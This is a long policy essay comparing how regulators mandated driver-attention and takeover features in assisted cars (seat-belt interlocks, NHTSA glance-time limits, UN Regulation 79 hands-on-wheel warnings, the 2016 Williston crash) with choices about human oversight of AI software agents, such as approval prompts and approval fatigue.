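# What the regulation of driver-assistance interfaces teaches about requiring human oversight of AI agents

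## Supervising a machine, and the choice of when to regulate it

Driver-assistance systems do part of the driving while a person remains responsible for the rest. The simplest warn the driver or brake in an emergency. The more capable ones steer and hold speed for long stretches of motorway, so the driver's job becomes supervising a machine. People do this job badly in some well-documented ways. Vehicle regulators have been deciding when to make safety equipment compulsory for more than fifty years. Since cars with the more capable systems spread in the 2010s, regulators have also had to decide when to require features that keep a supervising driver attentive and able to take control. A requirement for such features is an interface mandate, meaning a legal rule on how a machine informs, checks or hands control to the person supervising it.

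Lawmakers now face a similar decision about software agents, AI systems that use tools to carry out tasks such as running commands, sending messages or making payments. The car rules are a useful precedent because regulators acted early in some cases and late in others, and we can compare the results.

### Levels 2 and 3 on the same motorway

SAE International, an association of engineers, publishes a scale of driving automation that runs from Level 0, where the car gives warnings and momentary help, to Level 5, where the car drives under all conditions. The problem of supervision is sharpest at Levels 2 and 3. A Level 2 system (partial automation) steers and controls speed, but the driver is responsible for the driving and must watch the road at all times (SAE, 2021). A Level 3 system (conditional automation) drives by itself under set conditions, and the person may look away but must take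 over when the car signals (SAE, 2021). *Levels of Automation*, a one-page summary from the US vehicle-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), describes Level 2 as "You drive, you monitor" and Level 3 as "System drives, you must be available to take over upon request".

*Levels of Automation*, by the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a carmakers' association, illustrates Level 2 with a car in a slow motorway queue. One function keeps the car's distance from the vehicle ahead, and another keeps it in its lane. Suppose the queue reaches roadworks, where the old lane markings now lead towards a barrier. The driver, as supervisor, is supposed to notice the danger and step in. The car may follow the old markings without warning, because Level 2 automation has no duty to warn of a problem, as the safety engineer Phil Koopman points out in *Level 2 Automated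 Vehicle Safety*. In practice, a driver who steps in too late often takes the blame for the crash.

In the same queue, a driver using a Level 3 system may be reading. When the car can no longer interpret the markings, or when the queue clears and traffic moves faster than the system can handle, the car issues a takeover request, a signal for the driver to resume driving (UN rules call it a transition demand). The time the driver then has to take control is called the time budget. If the driver doesn't respond, the car carries out a minimal risk manoeuvre, an automatic action to reach a safer state, such as slowing to a stop. The driver is still more than a passenger because, in rare cases such as a mechanical failure, they may have to take over without any request, according to the Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Level 3 Automated Driving*.

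Level 2 requires a person to constantly watch a machine that seldom needs help, while Level 3 lets them do something else but requires them to take over quickly. Koopman says it has been known since about 1950 that even trained operators struggle to pay attention to boring tasks. People also become less watchful as an automated system proves reliable. This is called automation complacency, and it grows as the machine improves. In Koopman's example, after a car has stopped correctly at 999 stop signs in a row, hardly any supervisor will have a foot ready at the thousandth. Koopman also says a drive can go from normal to fatal within roughly ten seconds, while a person who has tuned out can need tens of seconds to understand the situation again.

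A car's level on the scale depends on what its maker declares. A car that handles junctions and traffic lights, and looks much like a robotaxi from outside, is still Level 2 if its maker says that a human supervisor is responsible for safety. Many US state laws on automated vehicles apply only from Level 3 upwards, so a company can avoid them by keeping a person nominally in charge. Koopman calls this the Level 2 loophole. It gives makers a legal reason to make a person responsible for supervising the car, whether or not that person can do it.

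### Watching the driver, and the problem of proxies

The takeover request, which informs the driver, is one of three interface features that regulators have tried to specify in law. The second is driver monitoring, which checks whether the driver is attentive through steering-wheel contact or a camera on the eyes and head. The third is the distraction limit, which constrains the equipment by limiting how long a device in the car, such as a navigation screen, may draw the driver's eyes from the road. It is an older idea and applies even to cars with no automation.

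Monitoring also has to trigger an adequate response from the car, which a system could fail to provide even after detecting inattention. After a crash that investigators attribute to inattention, Koopman would ask whether the monitoring system detected the lapse, and then whether the car did anything beyond sounding an alert, such as slowing down and, if the driver still failed to respond, stopping in a safe place.

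No sensor detects attention itself, so engineers use a proxy, something easy to detect that stands in for attention or judgement. One kind of sensor registers force on the steering wheel, from which the car infers that a hand is on the wheel and that the driver is watching the road. Koopman describes purpose-made devices and found objects that fooled such sensors while the driver paid no attention at all. Cameras that track the driver's gaze also measure a proxy, though eyes on the road are closer to attention than a hand on the wheel. Some drivers have worn sunglasses to block the tracking, or held a phone above the steering wheel so that they appeared to look ahead. A good proxy seldom gives the wrong result in ordinary use and is hard for a driver to fool on purpose.

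### Who checks the car, and against what kind of rule

Countries differ in who must show that a car meets the rules, and when. Under type approval, which Europe and China use, an authority approves a vehicle model before the maker may sell it. Under self-certification, the US system, makers declare that they meet federal standards and the regulator, NHTSA, acts afterwards through investigations and recalls. NHTSA's *New Manufacturers Handbook* (2025) explains that the agency certifies no vehicles and that the law requires makers to exercise "reasonable care" in certifying their own. European and US requirements have also diverged. The European Transport Safety Council's *Comparative Overview EU-US Vehicle Standards* lists warnings for drowsy and for distracted drivers among the European requirements with no US counterpart.

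The choice of system probably affects when rules are written. An authority that must approve a new feature before sale needs a standard to judge it by, so it is under pressure to write a rule while experience is limited. A regulator under self-certification can let a feature that no standard covers go on sale and learn from the results, at the risk that those results are crashes. Both systems also inherit the older practice of assessing the safety of the vehicle and the skill of the driver separately, which the International Transport Forum (ITF), an intergovernmental body, notes in *AI, Machine Learning and Regulation* (2025). Interface mandates fall between these two assessments because they are rules for the vehicle, but their success depends on what the driver does.

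Rules also differ in what they prescribe. A design rule prescribes the means, such as a camera in every car aimed at the driver's face. A performance rule prescribes a measured result, such as detecting within a stated time that the driver has looked away, and leaves the means to the maker. The boundary is less clear than these definitions suggest. The Mercatus Center, a US research institute, cites a 1988 case against General Motors in which the court remarked that requiring that drivers can see in the dark is not very different from requiring lights. According to The Regulatory Review's *The Performance of Regulatory Performance Standards*, the White House budget office has gone further, calling it misleading to describe a rule as a performance standard when there is only one feasible way to meet it.

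Economists and regulators generally favour performance rules because these rules let firms find cheaper or better solutions. In *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards* (The Regulatory Review, 2017), the legal scholar Cary Coglianese argues that there is little evidence that they work better. Firms may "teach to the test", doing what the measurement requires but not necessarily what the rule is meant to achieve. Regulators may also measure one thing and miss another. The first US air-bag standard used crash-test dummies the size of an average adult man, and air bags that met it put children and smaller adults at added risk until the government wrote a more sophisticated test.

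This criticism applies strongly to driver attention, because the measured result is nearly always a proxy. A rule that a car must warn a driver whose hands leave the wheel is written as a performance rule, with a timed test and a pass mark, but it only secures hand contact. US law also favors proxies, because it requires standards to be stated in objective terms, which courts have taken to mean measurements that a tester can repeat. Testers can easily measure force on a wheel this way, but it is very hard for them to measure whether the driver would have seen the barrier.

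### Three ways to supervise a software agent

The supervisor of a software agent has more options than a driver. Suppose a company asks an agent to pay its overdue invoices. The company can require approval before each action, so that the agent prepares each payment and shows an approval prompt, a request that a person allow or refuse an action before the agent takes it. It can also let the agent pay on its own while somebody watches the log with the power to stop it, or have a person review the record afterwards and reverse any payments that can still be reversed. A company can mix these forms, for instance by requiring approval only above a certain sum. Lawmakers, who began drafting legal definitions of human oversight of AI in 2021, have to choose among these forms or leave the choice open.

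Each form of oversight depends on a different human ability. Watching an agent resembles Level 2 driving, since both rely on a person who has little to do until something goes wrong. Review afterwards relieves the person of time pressure, but it works only where mistakes can wait to be corrected, and it has no real equivalent on a motorway. Approval lets the person decide at the right moment but interrupts them often. As the interruptions increase, so does approval fatigue, the habit of accepting prompts without examining them. A click on "approve" is then a proxy measure, like a hand on the wheel, because the software records the same click whether or not the person read the payee's name.

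### Collingridge's dilemma of control

The British scholar David Collingridge gave the best-known account of the problem of when to regulate a technology in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Croy (1996) explains in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* that people can avoid a technology's harm only if somebody knows that the harm exists or is coming, and if the technology can be changed. Collingridge argued that these conditions seldom hold at the same time. Early on, a society can still change a technology but knows too little about its effects to justify doing so. Later the effects are plain, but "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

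Collingridge's own example was the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could have foreseen air pollution or the trouble with leaded petrol. By the time the damage was obvious, other technologies and habits had grown up around the car and would have to change with it. Interface features can also become harder to change, though on a smaller scale. A maker can alter a warning with a software update, but if cars left the factory without a camera, it would have to install one in each car.

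Collingridge thought early prediction was hopeless, and so advised favoring decisions whose mistakes can be found quickly and undone easily. Genus and Stirling list related remedies, including keeping several technical options open and managing how a technology becomes entrenched. Croy objects that being able to correct mistakes costs money, and deciding how much to spend requires some idea of how bad the mistakes will be. If nobody in 1908 could foresee air pollution, nobody could have judged how much to spend on monitoring it. Croy resolves this by denying that ignorance is so complete for most technologies, since the consequences of the electric car were far easier to forecast in 1990 than those of the car were in 1908.

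*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, supports that moderate reading with evidence from several decades of environmental and safety regulation. It finds that the tension between knowledge and control is real but less disabling than Collingridge's starkest wording implies. Control has worked best when a new technology caused harm in a familiar way, as with pollutants whose chemistry scientists already understood. It has worked less well when the risk depends heavily on how people respond to an innovation, and when the technology is a diffuse, loosely defined set of capabilities.

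Driver supervision falls somewhere between these groups. Regulators of Level 2 systems knew more than the legislators of 1908 did, because complacency was a familiar mechanism long before any car could steer itself. But they were still uncertain how drivers would behave with a particular system and which sensor would detect complacency. Software agents look harder to regulate, because the people supervising them are prone to the same complacency and no one can list all the agents' tasks in advance.

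### Telling a premature mandate from a delayed one

When NHTSA asked for comments on how to regulate automated driving in its *Framework for Automated Driving System Safety* (2020), it gave a cautionary example of the dilemma from its own history, a brake standard for heavy vehicles. The standard required large trucks to stop in far shorter distances than they could at the time, without locking their wheels. In effect, this forced makers to fit antilock computers on each axle. The computers proved unreliable, and combined with the more powerful new brakes they raised the risk of losing control. Outside interference with early sensors left some trucks with no brakes at all. A federal appeals court struck down requirements of the standard, finding it neither reasonable nor practicable when it took effect.

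NHTSA contrasts this with electronic stability control, which helps prevent skids. Development for passenger cars began in the late 1980s, and by 1995 three makers had installed it on some models. NHTSA studied crash data, found a clear benefit, and then proposed to require the technology, which 29 percent of model-year 2006 vehicles already had. The agency presents this as the normal and sensible order. A critic could point out that for about a decade most buyers went without a device that worked. NHTSA was also arguing for patience when it chose these examples, so they illustrate the danger of haste but are weak evidence of how common it is.

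One can compare cases like these by applying the same three checks to each rule, using only what people could have known on the date of the decision.

- **Was harm documented?** Crash investigations, injury data or controlled studies should connect the harm to the lapse that the feature is meant to prevent.
- **Did a valid test exist?** Repeatability is not enough. A test is valid if systems that score well on it also do better in real use. The truck-brake rule had a measurable stopping distance, and meeting it still made some trucks more dangerous.
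- **How far had the product spread?** Wide use supplies evidence and raises the cost of change, so this check tracks both sides of Collingridge's dilemma. NHTSA usually buys vehicles on the market to try out a proposed standard, and in 2020 no car with an automated driving system was on sale for it to buy.

A mandate is premature if it fixes a particular solution before there is evidence that the solution works or a valid test for it. A mandate is delayed if regulators issue it long after the harm is documented and a workable test exists, or never issue it, and the delay is worse when the product is already in wide use. The product's age alone doesn't determine whether a mandate is premature or delayed. A rule issued in a product's first year can be well founded, and one issued after twenty years can still be premature if it locks in a bad proxy.

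The hard cases are those where harm is on record but no valid test exists yet. A regulator can still act without imposing a full mandate. It can require makers to report incidents, as ITF recommends for automated vehicles, and this requirement may extend to near misses. It can also write what NHTSA calls an "if-equipped" standard, which sets minimum performance for cars that have a system but doesn't require anyone to install one. Reporting is especially important because it provides the evidence of harm that regulators need. If nobody has to record failures of supervision, harm can go undocumented for years while a regulator waits for proof.

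## The seat-belt interlock and voluntary distraction limits, 1974 to 2016

The seat-belt interlock of model year 1974 kept a car from starting until the people in front had fastened their belts. It mostly worked, unlike the truck-brake standard, which failed because of unreliable hardware. Drivers rejected the interlock anyway, and before the end of 1974 Congress had forbidden NHTSA to require it. Nearly forty years later, the agency set voluntary limits on how long a built-in screen may draw a driver's eyes from the road.

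### The interlock of model year 1974

NHTSA meant the interlock as a stopgap. It wanted passive restraints (air bags or automatic belts), which protect people without any action on their part. From January 1972, manufacturers could install either passive restraints or a reminder system, with a light and buzzer that ran for at least a minute if anyone in front was unbelted with the car in gear. Nearly all chose the reminder. The Transportation Research Board's *Buckling Up* (2004) recounts that drivers easily silenced it by leaving the belt buckled and tucked behind the seat, or by knotting it so that it stayed pulled out.

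The interlock was supposed to defeat both tricks. From 15 August 1973, a new car would start only if the front belts were latched or pulled out more than four inches, and the electronics checked that each person sat down before buckling up. A warning sounded if anyone unfastened a belt during the trip. Makers could have fitted automatic belts but chose interlocks, according to the Center for Public Health Law's *The Seat-Belt Story* (2001). An opinion piece in The Detroit Bureau, sympathetic to the device, puts their lead time at six months.

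Before the rule took effect, NHTSA had funded only one study of the interlock that the Transportation Research Board could find, and it used rental cars. The main figures from before and after the rule, all from the Board's review, are these:

| Drivers observed | No reminder | Light and buzzer | Interlock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rental cars, before the rule | 23% of trips belted | 49–51% | 56% |
| Cars at 138 sites in and around six cities | 23% of drivers belted (1972 models) | 28% (1973 models) | 59% (1974 models) |
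| Cars in 19 cities | – | about 28% | about 67% |

The rental study was misleading about the interlock's main advantage. It found no significant difference between the interlock and a plain buzzer, because people seldom bother to disable a buzzer in a car they will soon return. Owners did disable buzzers, so in ordinary traffic the buzzer achieved little, while the interlock roughly doubled belt use. But a third of the drivers in the study said they would disconnect the system in their own car, and those with the more demanding systems liked them less. Many owners later did disconnect their interlocks, and belt use in interlock cars fell over time.

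Only 11 to 14 percent of Americans wore seat belts at the time, according to NHTSA figures reported by Marist Poll. The interlock therefore required most drivers to adopt a new habit on every trip, even when they only wanted to idle the engine or move the car a few yards. Many complained to Congress. The House of Representatives overwhelmingly passed a bill by Louis Wyman of New Hampshire to ban the device. When Automotive Fleet published *Air Bag Or Bag Of Wind?* on 1 November 1974, only the ban's final wording seemed to be in doubt.

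The resulting law barred NHTSA from requiring either an interlock or a continuous buzzer. The agency instead required a light and chime lasting four to eight seconds in cars built after February 1975. The Transportation Research Board found no empirical basis for that duration. When researchers watched drivers leave a rental terminal at Phoenix airport, 13.1 percent of those with the eight-second reminder wore lap and shoulder belts, compared with 12.8 percent of those with no reminder. The short reminder was still the federal standard in 2004. The National Academies noted at about that time that the 1974 law still prevented NHTSA from requiring better reminders, even though belt use was 75 percent in the United States and 90 to 95 percent in Canada and Australia. Most of the rise in American belt use by then had come from state laws requiring people to wear belts, and from police enforcement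 of those laws.

The interlock mandate was slightly premature. The harm was clear and every new car already had belts, but NHTSA lacked evidence from people who had used the device for months in their own cars. A year's trial in private cars would probably have revealed both the large gain in belt use and the resentment. The replacement had even less evidence behind it, but it lasted for decades because it didn't annoy drivers.

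### The 2-second and 12-second limits

The Transportation Research Board wrote in 2004 that NHTSA and the carmakers were still wary of technology that drivers might find intrusive. Distraction limits partly avoid this problem because they constrain the carmaker's design and don't check on the driver every trip. The Alliance of Automobile Manufacturers already had voluntary limits, last updated in 2006. In April 2013, NHTSA issued stricter limits for devices built into cars and light trucks that drivers operate by hand and eye (NHTSA 2013). These aren't legally binding either.

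The main test takes place in a driving simulator. Twenty-four people, half of them women and spread evenly over four age groups, practise a task until they are comfortable with it. Each then performs it once while following another car at 50 miles per hour. The task should stay available while driving only if at least 21 of the 24 people meet each of three limits:

- no more than 15 percent of their glances away from the road, rounded up to a whole glance, last longer than 2 seconds
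- their average glance lasts no more than 2 seconds
- their glances add up to no more than 12 seconds for the whole task.

A maker can instead use an occlusion test, which needs no simulator. The participant wears goggles that alternate between clear and opaque every 1.5 seconds, imitating a driver looking back and forth between screen and road. Each participant does the task five times. The task passes if, for at least 21 of the 24 participants, the goggles are clear for an average of 12 seconds or less per attempt, the equivalent of eight looks.

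Suppose a participant in the simulator changes the radio station with seven glances, six of 1.1 seconds and one of 2.3. The total is 8.9 seconds and the average is about 1.3. One glance is longer than 2 seconds, but 15 percent of the glances may be, which for seven glances rounds up to two. This participant meets all three limits, and if at least 20 others do as well, the task passes. Now suppose another participant enters a street address with 14 glances of 1.2 seconds each. The glances add up to 16.8 seconds, which exceeds the limit on total glance time. If three more participants also exceed it, the maker should disable address entry while the car is being driven. NHTSA counts entering the city, street and house number as one task, so a maker can't pass by testing them separately.

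The carmakers' association pointed out that in NHTSA's own track data, 85 percent of drivers tuned the radio within 8.1 seconds in one car and within 17.6 seconds in another. The first radio would easily meet the 12-second limit on total time. The second would almost certainly fail, since about 15 percent of drivers, or three to four in a group of 24, needed more than 17.6 seconds, and others presumably needed between 12 and 17.6. The association argued from these figures that the limit was arbitrary. They are also a good argument for testing each product, because the same task took much longer in one car than in the other.

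For some functions NHTSA recommended a lock-out whatever the test might show. These were:

- video unrelated to driving
- most photographs and graphics
- text that scrolls by itself
- typing for messages or web browsing
- the text of books, web pages, social media, advertisements and messages.

Reversing cameras and simple two-dimensional maps were exempt. The lock-out would apply whenever the engine was running and the car wasn't in park, even at a red light, whereas the carmakers' own limits didn't apply below 5 miles per hour. The 2012 draft would also have locked out entering an address and dialling a ten-digit number, Vehicle Service Pros reported. In the final version, NHTSA used the test to decide whether to allow such tasks.

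### Where the numbers came from

The 2-second figure comes from crashes and near-crashes recorded in the 100-Car Naturalistic Driving Study. The Virginia Tech Transportation Institute put cameras and sensors in 100 cars and recorded 241 drivers over about two million miles in 2003 and 2004. The risk of a crash or near-crash rose substantially when drivers looked away from the road for more than 2 seconds of a 6-second period. The study recorded 82 crashes, many of them minor, and only 15 were reported to the police. It also predates the smartphone, and none of its drivers sent a text message.

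NHTSA based the 12-second limit on tuning a radio by hand. It reasoned that no new task should distract a driver more than this one, which society had accepted for decades. In a simulator test of 90 people, 85 percent tuned the radio on their first attempt with less than 11.97 seconds of looking away from the road. In test-track trials, the corresponding figure was 12.1 seconds.

The carmakers had started from the same idea and arrived at 20 seconds. Their association multiplied the glance length that 85 percent of drivers stay under, about 2 seconds, by the number of glances that 85 percent stay under, about 10. But few drivers exceed both figures. If glance length and number of glances were independent, only 0.15 × 0.15, or about 2 percent of drivers, would do so, and people who take long glances probably take fewer of them. NHTSA reworked the old data in three ways and got an average of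 12.33 seconds. The agency's statistics seem clearly better, but they show only how long it takes to tune a radio.

Carmakers complained that nobody had shown a 15-second task to be more dangerous than a 12-second one. NHTSA replied that risk rises with time spent looking away from the road and that it did not need to know the exact relationship. Several commenters cited two newer analyses of the 100-Car data, which suggested that a single long glance just before the event matters more than the total time spent looking away. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, wanted the 8-second limit that Japanese carmakers used. That limit applies to the average driver and corresponds to roughly 10.5 seconds on NHTSA's measure. It also does not restrict the length of a single glance, so a task that required one 8-second glance could pass.

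The 2-second limit therefore has firmer evidence than the 12-second limit, which is a convention backed by a careful measurement. Both limits are proxies, because a driver can keep every glance short and still miss what matters, as in a later San Antonio crash where each glance was under 2 seconds.

### Why NHTSA chose guidelines

NHTSA gave four reasons for not writing a binding standard. It wanted more research on distraction, the technology was changing fast, and it didn't have enough data to estimate what a rule would achieve. The fourth reason was both legal and technical, because a US standard needs a repeatable test and people differ in how they glance.

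Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety disputed each point. It argued that technology is always changing and that looking away from the road is equally dangerous whichever device causes it. On data, it cited police reports for 2010 that attributed 26,000 crashes, or one every 20 minutes, to drivers using a control or device built into the car. NHTSA conceded that its reasons did not necessarily prevent it from regulating. It decided against regulating because it believed most manufacturers would comply anyway, since many had taken part in its meetings and commented in detail.

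Volkswagen and other carmakers asked NHTSA not to issue new guidelines until the results of a much larger study of everyday driving were available. NHTSA estimated that waiting would delay them by about three years, at a time when crashes involving some form of distraction were killing roughly 3,000 people a year. It went ahead without waiting for the study.

NHTSA thus treated the same evidence as good enough for voluntary limits but too thin for a rule. That is defensible, but on the three checks the case for a binding limit was stronger than NHTSA allowed. Harm from distraction in general was well documented, although built-in devices accounted for only 3 percent of recorded distraction crashes, probably an undercount. A detailed test existed, and at least its limit on long glances had some connection to crashes. Large touchscreens were less common than they later became, so makers could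 have changed their designs cheaply. NHTSA could also have written a binding limit as an "if-equipped" standard.

### Phones, and what the makers did next

The 2013 guidelines were the first of three planned phases, with phones and add-on devices to follow in the second and voice controls in the third. The first phase therefore left out a large part of the problem. Police reports for 2010 linked 47,000 crashes to mobile phones, nearly twice the figure for built-in equipment, though the two categories overlap. Phones are harder to limit because the phone has to detect whether the driver or a passenger is using it. NHTSA (2016) published proposed guidelines for portable and add-on devices on 5 December 2016. These would also have been voluntary, and the agency appears never to have issued a final version.

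It is hard to judge how well carmakers followed the guidelines for built-in devices. NHTSA thought new and heavily revised models could meet them from about the spring of 2016, and it promised to test cars that were on sale. But carmakers did not have to run the tests or certify the results. Autoblog (2013) reported that the agency also considered adding the guidelines to its five-star safety ratings, which would have given carmakers a commercial reason to comply.

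Heise's *Chinese government demands buttons and switches for important functions* describes carmakers moving even basic functions to touchscreens, to varying degrees, and suggests that the main motive was probably to save money. This doesn't prove that they ignored NHTSA's guidelines, because a well-designed screen can pass the 12-second test. The guidelines were also unclear about the functions that later caused most concern. NHTSA excluded wipers and indicators because it considered them part of driving, but it included any task performed through a multi-function display, so a carmaker could have read the guidelines as either covering or excluding wipers controlled from a screen.

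### Buttons return

The pressure to reverse the trend came from Europe and China. In January 2026 Euro NCAP, a European programme that rates car safety in stars, began to reward physical controls for five functions: indicators, hazard lights, wipers, the horn and the emergency call. ETSC's *Euro NCAP*, a summary by the European Transport Safety Council, presents these controls as necessary for a top rating, but Autocar India says that five stars are still possible without them, though harder to get. Either way, a maker can still sell a car without them, because Euro NCAP cannot ban cars. The ratings also reward cameras that track the driver's eyes, a technology that EU law now requires for distraction warnings.

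China has made physical controls a condition of sale. Its standard on vehicle controls, GB 4094, was still a draft in March 2026, according to IGARR's *China* (2026). San Vicente's *Fin du tout-tactile* (2026) reported in July that the government had adopted the requirement. Internet Info Agency's *MIIT Proposes Mandatory Physical Buttons for 19 Driving Functions, Effective July 2027* (2026) still called it a draft on 17 August, but that report was probably out of date, because The Next Web's *A rethink for China’s carmakers as regulators tell them to fix quality* (2026) gave the standard's final number, GB 4094-2026, on 29 August.

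According to The Next Web, the standard applies to 19 functions, including the gear selector, the wipers, the hazard lights and the off switch for driver assistance. Each control must have a fixed position and a surface at least 10 millimetres square, and it must work when the power fails. New models must comply from July 2027, and already approved models must comply from January 2028.

China's standard is a design rule, whereas NHTSA had recommended a performance test. An inspector can check a button with a ruler, without recruiting 24 volunteers, running a simulator or arguing about the 85th percentile. But a button is another proxy for low distraction. A row of identical switches might keep a driver's eyes off the road for longer than a good screen and still pass. The risk is small for wipers and indicators, which drivers have worked with stalks and switches for decades, and larger for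 functions without that history. Because the rule came so late, it also applies to cars designed around a screen, and their makers have until 2028 to put the switches back.

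## Hands on the wheel as the test of attention, 2015 to 2020

A well-placed button shortens the time a driver spends looking away, but it doesn't show whether the driver watches the road the rest of the time. That became a bigger problem around 2015, when carmakers began to sell Level 2 systems that could hold a lane for minutes at a time. The UN's steering regulation came to permit continuous lane-keeping only if the car could detect the driver's hands on the wheel, a condition the United States did not set.

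### The warning sequence in UN Regulation 79

UN Regulation 79 covers steering equipment in the countries that apply it, including those of the European Union but not the United States. It traditionally dealt mainly with the mechanical link between the steering wheel and the road wheels. The amended text, the United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 79* (2018), also sets rules for several categories of electronic steering. Category A is for parking, at no more than about 10 km/h. Category B1 helps the driver keep the car in its lane, up to a speed that the maker declares. Category B2 would keep the car in its lane for extended periods without further command from the driver, and the regulation excludes it until specific provisions exist. A maker could therefore get approval for continuous lane-keeping only as assistance to a driver who held the wheel.

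Whenever B1 steering is active above 10 km/h, or above the system's own minimum speed if that is higher, the car must have a means of detecting that the driver is holding the wheel. If the driver lets go, the car must respond in this order:

| Latest time after letting go | What the car must do | Distance covered at 130 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 15 seconds | Show a picture of hands on a steering wheel | 540 m |
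| 30 seconds | Turn the hands or the wheel in the picture red and sound a warning | 1.1 km |
| 60 seconds | Switch off the automatic steering and sound a different alarm for at least 5 seconds, or until the driver takes hold | 2.2 km |

The warnings end when the driver takes hold of the wheel, and the regulation sets no limit on how often the driver may let go again. It also requires no minimal risk manoeuvre. If the driver never responds, the car sounds its alarm and stops steering, but it does not have to slow down.

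Approval depends on a track test. A driver switches the system on, lets go of the wheel and waits, once near the bottom of the system's speed range and once near the top. The car passes if it gives every signal on time. The maker must also explain to the testers how the car detects hands. The test doesn't check whether a driver could fool the sensor or where the driver is looking.

The drafters had practical reasons to prefer criteria that a tester can see. In September 2016, a UN working party considered changing another B1 warning, for a car drifting out of its lane. The draft required the warning when "the vehicle is going to leave the lane". *Proposal for amendments to GRRF-82-09* (GlobalAutoRegs, 2016) replaced this with the moment when a front tyre crosses the marking, because that was technically more specific. The final text uses the tyre criterion. A hand on the wheel is similarly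 practical to test, since a tester can see it and time it.

### What a torque sensor detects

Regulation 79 leaves the method of detection to the maker, and several makers chose to measure torque, the twisting force on the steering wheel. A driver's hands produce it through their weight and small corrections. The method cost little because cars with electric power steering already measure torque to set the level of assistance. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent agency that investigates accidents and can recommend changes but not order them, looked at the method after a fatal crash involving a Tesla. The NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) lists models from Infiniti, Mercedes-Benz, BMW, Audi and Volvo that also used it.

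Torque sensing makes errors in both directions. Hands resting lightly on the wheel may apply too little force to register. In one study, 14 people drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month, covering more than 12,000 miles with Tesla's Level 2 system, Autopilot, switched on. According to Electronics360, a trade site, they triggered 3,858 attention warnings, or roughly one every three miles, and about half came while the driver had one hand on the wheel. Drivers who get that many false alarms have good reason to treat the warning as a nuisance.

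The opposite error, treating an inattentive driver as attentive, is more dangerous. A driver can steady the wheel with one hand and read a phone in the other, and the sensor will register the hand but not where the driver is looking. Even a hand isn't necessary, because a driver can also turn the wheel with a leg or knee. *Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024) describes a volunteer who steered with a leg for more than 20 seconds at a time at over 55 mph, though with the automatic steering off. In some Teslas, using the turn signal or a button on the steering wheel also reset the hands-off timer.

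### Complacency in the laboratory and on the road

Research on automation complacency gave an early reason to doubt that hands were the right thing to check. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people run a simple flight simulation on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. The participants did a tracking task by hand and managed the fuel while an automatic routine watched for system malfunctions, and they had to notice any that it missed. The routine's reliability stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and alternated between the two every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, participants whose routine had constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting its failures than those whose routine alternated.

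When monitoring was the participants' only task, however, they detected failures very efficiently, and the routine's reliability made no difference. They failed when other work competed for their attention, which suggests that boredom alone doesn't explain why supervisors miss failures. The experiment was short and used a screen instead of a road, and people may well tire of pure monitoring on a long drive. But a phone gives a driver competing work, which draws the eyes first and may leave one hand on the wheel.

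Later field studies followed drivers in ordinary traffic. Reagan, Teoh and colleagues (2021), in *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial*, lent ten volunteers a Volvo S90 with Pilot Assist, a Level 2 system that uses torque sensing, and recorded all their trips with cameras and other instruments. The longer the volunteers used Pilot Assist, the more likely they were to handle a phone or take both hands off the wheel. With adaptive cruise control alone, which manages speed and distance but not steering, they were no more disengaged than in manual driving. Automating the steering therefore seems to have caused the increase in disengagement.

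The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, ran the study with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*, the lead researcher, Ian Reagan, says that signs of disengagement were more than twice as likely after a month with Pilot Assist as at the start. The Truth About Cars' *IIHS Study Underlines the Perils of Driver Disengagement* (2020) reports that drivers who were used to the system were over 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when driving manually. The baseline for that ratio is very small, since people rarely let go of the wheel when driving manually.

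The 2024 study by Reagan and colleagues covers 29 Volvo drivers and is more useful for judging the hands-on rule, because it reports hands and distraction separately. Volvo updated the software twice during the research, which split the drivers into three groups. The second update made the hands-off warning much more like the UN's, with a picture of two hands on a wheel that turned from amber to red and sounds that grew more urgent. Analysts coded video of driving on limited-access roads at over 25 mph. Their figures cover all such driving, manual as well as assisted:

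| Share of driving time | Group A, before the updates | Group B, after the first | Group C, after both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hands off the wheel | 0.6% | 0.1% | 0.7% |
| Any task needing eyes and hands, such as using a phone or eating | 13.4% | 11.8% | 22.6% |
| Holding a phone | 1.9% | 0.8% | 9.0% |

Even if drivers were distracted every time their hands were off the wheel, they had at least one hand (or a leg) on it for more than 95 percent of the time they spent on other tasks. A perfect hand sensor would have missed nearly all of this distraction. Some of it was harmless, since a person can hold a phone without looking at it.

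The third group, which had the most insistent warnings, was also the most distracted. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* reports that these drivers were distracted more than 30 percent of the time with Pilot Assist on. The new warnings didn't necessarily cause this, since the groups were small, and the researchers had recruited the third one by different criteria and given it training that emphasized the system's benefits. Reagan said the team couldn't be sure that the software explained the differences. Still, the results give no sign that a better reminder to hold the wheel made drivers watch the road.

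### Williston, May 2016

On the afternoon of 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S was heading east on a divided highway near Williston, Florida, at 74 mph with Autopilot on. An oncoming truck turned left across its path. The car ran under the trailer, which sheared off its roof and killed the driver. Neither the driver nor the car had braked. Tesla had not designed Autopilot to recognise crossing traffic, and the NTSB calculated that the driver had about ten seconds to see the truck and respond.

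Autopilot had been on for 37 minutes of the 41-minute trip. In that time it detected the driver's hands on the wheel seven times, for a total of 25 seconds. It displayed "Hold Steering Wheel" seven times and followed six of those warnings with a chime. It never sounded the second, louder chime, because the driver always touched the wheel in time, which restarted the sequence. At speeds above 45 mph, the software allowed between one and five minutes without hands on the wheel before the first warning.

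The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the truck driver's failure to yield, combined with the car driver's inattention due to overreliance on the automation. It also named Autopilot's design as a contributing factor because it permitted "prolonged disengagement from the driving task". The NTSB could not find out what the car driver was doing instead of watching the road.

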